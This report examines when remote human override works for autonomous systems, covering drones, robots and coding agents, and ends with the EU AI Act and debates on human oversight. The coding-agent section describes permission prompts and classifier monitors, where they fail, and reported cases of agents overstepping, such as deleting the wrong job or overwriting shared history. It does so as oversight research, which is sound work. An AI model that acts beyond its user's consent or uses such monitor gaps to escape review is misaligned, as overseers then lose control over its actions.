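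If a police officer mistakenly directs a car into a cyclist, SB 1246 has no rule on whether the officer's employer or the company should pay. Public bodies often have special protection against claims. The company would have followed a lawful order, but it also built the car and employed the person who passed the order on, so the cyclist's lawyers would probably sue it first.

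## What carries over to other autonomous systems

A remote veto works best on a car that has stopped somewhere safe and asks about something a person can judge from the pictures. Other machines can meet the same requirements, some of them more easily than a car can. Five conditions decide whether central human override suits a system:

1. The system can recognise its risky actions. It flags most of the dangerous ones before it carries them out, either because it estimates their risk well or because a fixed rule catches them.
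2. A safe waiting state exists. The system can pause, at little cost or danger, for as long as an answer normally takes.
3. The decision can wait for a human. The last moment for stopping the action comes later than the full response time, including any queue.
4. The human can see what matters. Her screen shows her something that distinguishes a dangerous action from a safe one that resembles it.
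5. Requests do not all arrive at once. The staff can keep up in the busiest minutes as well as in an average hour.

A system can meet the second condition but fail the third. For example, a hovering drone is in a safe waiting state, but if a helicopter approaches, the drone has to move before a slow answer arrives.

Doing well on the other conditions cannot make up for failing one. If a system flags a share *f* of its dangerous actions, the human answers a share *t* of those flags in time, and she correctly blocks a share *k* of the actions she answers in time, the veto stops *f* × *t* × *k* of the dangerous actions. At 90% each, that is 73%. If *k* drops to 14%, the veto stops only 11%, and even perfect flagging and a perfect radio link would raise that only to 14%.

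### Drones with one pilot for many aircraft

Current US rules, known as Part 107, bar most commercial drones from flying beyond the operator's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants waivers to individual companies. A general rule for such flights, Part 108, was still under federal review in early December 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

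FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for the delivery company Zipline shows how the agency deals with the five conditions. The waiver, valid until July 2027, lets one pilot fly up to ten drones without keeping them in view. The drones normally follow preplanned routes inside a virtual boundary. The control station must alert the pilot when a drone loses its link, crosses the boundary or performs badly. A machine can detect all three fairly reliably.

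The FAA requires Zipline to post enough human observers to watch at least two miles of airspace around each drone, rather than relying on the drones to notice other aircraft. A helicopter at 100 knots would cross those two miles in about a minute, which should be enough time for an observer to call the pilot and for the pilot to move one hovering drone. If several drones were in the way, the pilot would have much less time for each.

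Some decisions cannot wait even that long, so Zipline has to settle them before take-off. A drone that loses its link must follow a set route to regain contact, then a set procedure if that fails. Each drone also carries an independent system that can end the flight safely inside the permitted area.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. Loss of the GPS signal or an outside aircraft entering the area could affect all ten drones in the same minute. The waiver requires flights to stop in either case, so the pilot can at least give the whole group the same command without assessing each drone's situation separately.

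These permissions are tightly limited. Zipline may use this waiver only where access is restricted to participants, and may not carry other people's goods for payment. FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing, another delivery company, allowed one pilot to operate up to 50 drones, also on a restricted site. It expired in August 2025 and did not by itself permit flight beyond visual line of sight. Before operations began, Wing's drones had to fly to set points and hold there until someone visually confirmed their positions.

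Other companies have permission for smaller groups. Sunflower Labs can fly six security drones per pilot, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*, and DroneXL (2026) reports that the drone maker Skydio was approved to move from one drone per pilot to several. DroneDJ (2023) reported that Matternet received approval in 2023 for 20 drones per pilot, which its chief executive credited to the company's own test data.

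None of these ratios is a measured limit on what a pilot can handle. The FAA's BEYOND trial programme logged more than 70,000 flights in its first phase, over 48,000 of them beyond the pilot's sight, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*. Those totals would be more useful with the number of drones per pilot and interventions per flight.

Part 108 would change the human's job as well. In a fact sheet on the proposal, the FAA describes "flight coordinators" who would oversee the aircraft, intervene if necessary, and need no pilot certificate. Senator Markey's complaint about unlicensed robotaxi staff could apply to them too, though the FAA would require operators to run a training programme.

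### Robots on pavements and in warehouses

A delivery robot on a pavement is much lighter than a car and moves at about walking pace, so it can stop almost anywhere. The main exceptions are road crossings and narrow pavements, where a stationary robot can trap a wheelchair user.

Staffing depends on how much of the work the robot does. In 2019 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that Kiwibot, which delivered food around the Berkeley campus, had workers in Colombia who each guided up to three robots. They sent each robot a new waypoint every five to ten seconds. A worker with three robots therefore sent one about every two or three seconds, which is closer to remote driving than to answering requests.

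Plus One Robotics, which makes software for robot arms that sort parcels, has advertised that one remote "crew chief" can look after as many as 50 robots. Assuming each request takes five seconds, the fan-out formula implies that an arm must work alone for just over four minutes between requests. The 50-robot figure is the vendor's claim, but it is plausible for this job because a suction gripper can detect that it has picked up nothing, the arm can wait, and a camera over the bin shows the crew chief nearly everything she needs. Many requests may still arrive at once when none of the arms in the building can handle a new type of packaging.

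Warehouse picking probably meets the five conditions better than any other case here, partly because little is at stake. A wrong answer from the crew chief usually results in a dropped parcel, so her job is more to keep the work moving than to prevent harm. Where a heavy robot shares an aisle with people, it cannot wait for her to stop it, so an on-board sensor has to trigger the stop.

### Software agents that ask before they act

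A software agent is a program, built on a language model, that does tasks by running commands, editing files and using other services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run software this way. In their older default modes, they asked the user to approve many commands before running them. This permission prompt gives the user a binding veto, which most robotaxi companies avoid. The agent cannot run the command without approval, so it waits if the user is away.

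Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its undated post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic therefore ran a direct test. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, blocked the command. They blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

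The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it caught. A human check on everything the classifier let through would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Six is a small number, and people might pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts, but the result fits the earlier warning that two judges who fail on the same cases add little to each other.

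The testers were not protecting their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The company separately compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users had chosen between manual approval and the classifier themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

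Many users had already given up the veto. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with approval prompts bypassed. OpenAI explains that a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff had gone further and allowed every command that began with "python", which covers nearly anything a computer can do.

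Experienced users keep some control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. Interrupting the agent also can't restore a file it has already deleted.

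### What replaced the prompts

Both companies now offer an automatic reviewer in the user's place. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but has no network access. When it wants to do something outside, a second agent approves or refuses. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
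- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue.
- After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Under the old arrangement, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, and answering them at ten seconds each would have taken two hours. Answering three requests at that rate takes half a minute, and they are worth examining carefully because the reviewer has already refused each of them once.

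Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. Anthropic made this arrangement the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

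In Anthropic's published evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the missed cases, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

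The human who gave the instruction has an advantage here because she knows what she meant by it. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why software is a different problem

Pausing a software agent usually does little harm. A paused agent doesn't block an ambulance, as a stopped car can, although one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. Most agents therefore meet the second and third conditions better than a car does.

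They do worse on the fourth. A person can understand a picture of a street at a glance, but a command that runs a script may not show what the script does, and the agent may have written that script a minute earlier. Plans are easier to judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans before answering.

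An agent's requests for help are a poor guide to danger. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so it can detect some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may have no doubts. When told to "cancel my job", one of Anthropic's agents picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

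Both companies therefore use fixed rules, rather than the agent's judgment, to decide which actions need a review. This is more dependable, but the rules also have gaps. In the OpenAI snapshot, nobody reviewed the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox.

Users can also often undo what a software agent does, a remedy they lack with a car. Anthropic sampled actions from its customers' agents, and its own model classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. If that share held for the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot, about 80 would be irreversible. Requiring human approval only for those would interrupt users far less often than the old prompts did.

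| Condition | Drones under US waivers | Pavement and warehouse robots | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises risky actions | Yes for lost links and boundaries; observers watch for other aircraft | Yes for failed grips; less so at road crossings | Partly, through fixed rules; the agent's own doubts are unreliable |
| Safe waiting state | Holding in the air, while the battery lasts | Yes, except on a crossing or in somebody's way | Usually |
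| Decision can wait | Route changes can; avoiding an aircraft allows a minute at best | Usually, but not when a person is in the robot's path | Nearly always |
| Human sees what matters | Yes, with flight data and observers | Usually | Poorly for single commands, better for plans |
| Requests are spread out | No, but one order can cover the whole group | Mostly | Not if one user runs many agents |

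### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

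For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles the second opinion suggested earlier for school buses.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Act leaves cars and civil drones largely to vehicle and aviation law, and an ordinary coding agent is not high-risk unless somebody uses it for a listed purpose.

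The article describes what an overseer must be able to do, but it sets no minimum for how often she must succeed. A permission prompt, for example, lets the user refuse and stop, but Anthropic's testers still let through six out of seven dangerous commands.

### A human who absorbs the blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made this criticism before the Act passed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that requiring it does harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame from the agency that bought it to the employee overseeing it. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

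In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object to the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The combination can also have the weaknesses of both, or new ones from the handover between them. The paper distinguishes several jobs a human might do, such as correcting errors, slowing a process down, protecting the dignity of the people affected, or being available to take the blame. A law that requires "a human" without choosing among these jobs may provide only someone to blame. Koopman's warning about blaming robotaxi assistants concerns the same problem.

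Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and still reject the conclusion that such rules are futile. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight works when the person has real power over the system, access to the relevant information, control over her own actions, and suitable intentions. On that view, a job that leaves a tired user facing her hundredth command prompt is badly designed. Article 14 supports this reading because it requires *effective* oversight and names automation bias. Defenders can add that some decisions need a responsible person even where software is more accurate, because someone who loses a job or a loan should be able to appeal to a person with the authority to change the result.

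The defenders are right that design matters a great deal, as the difference between plans and single commands suggests. But their reply puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the human, roughly where Green wanted it. Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can test this directly. Before accepting a remote human as a safeguard, a regulator could ask robotaxi companies for their results on the recorded-scene test suggested earlier.
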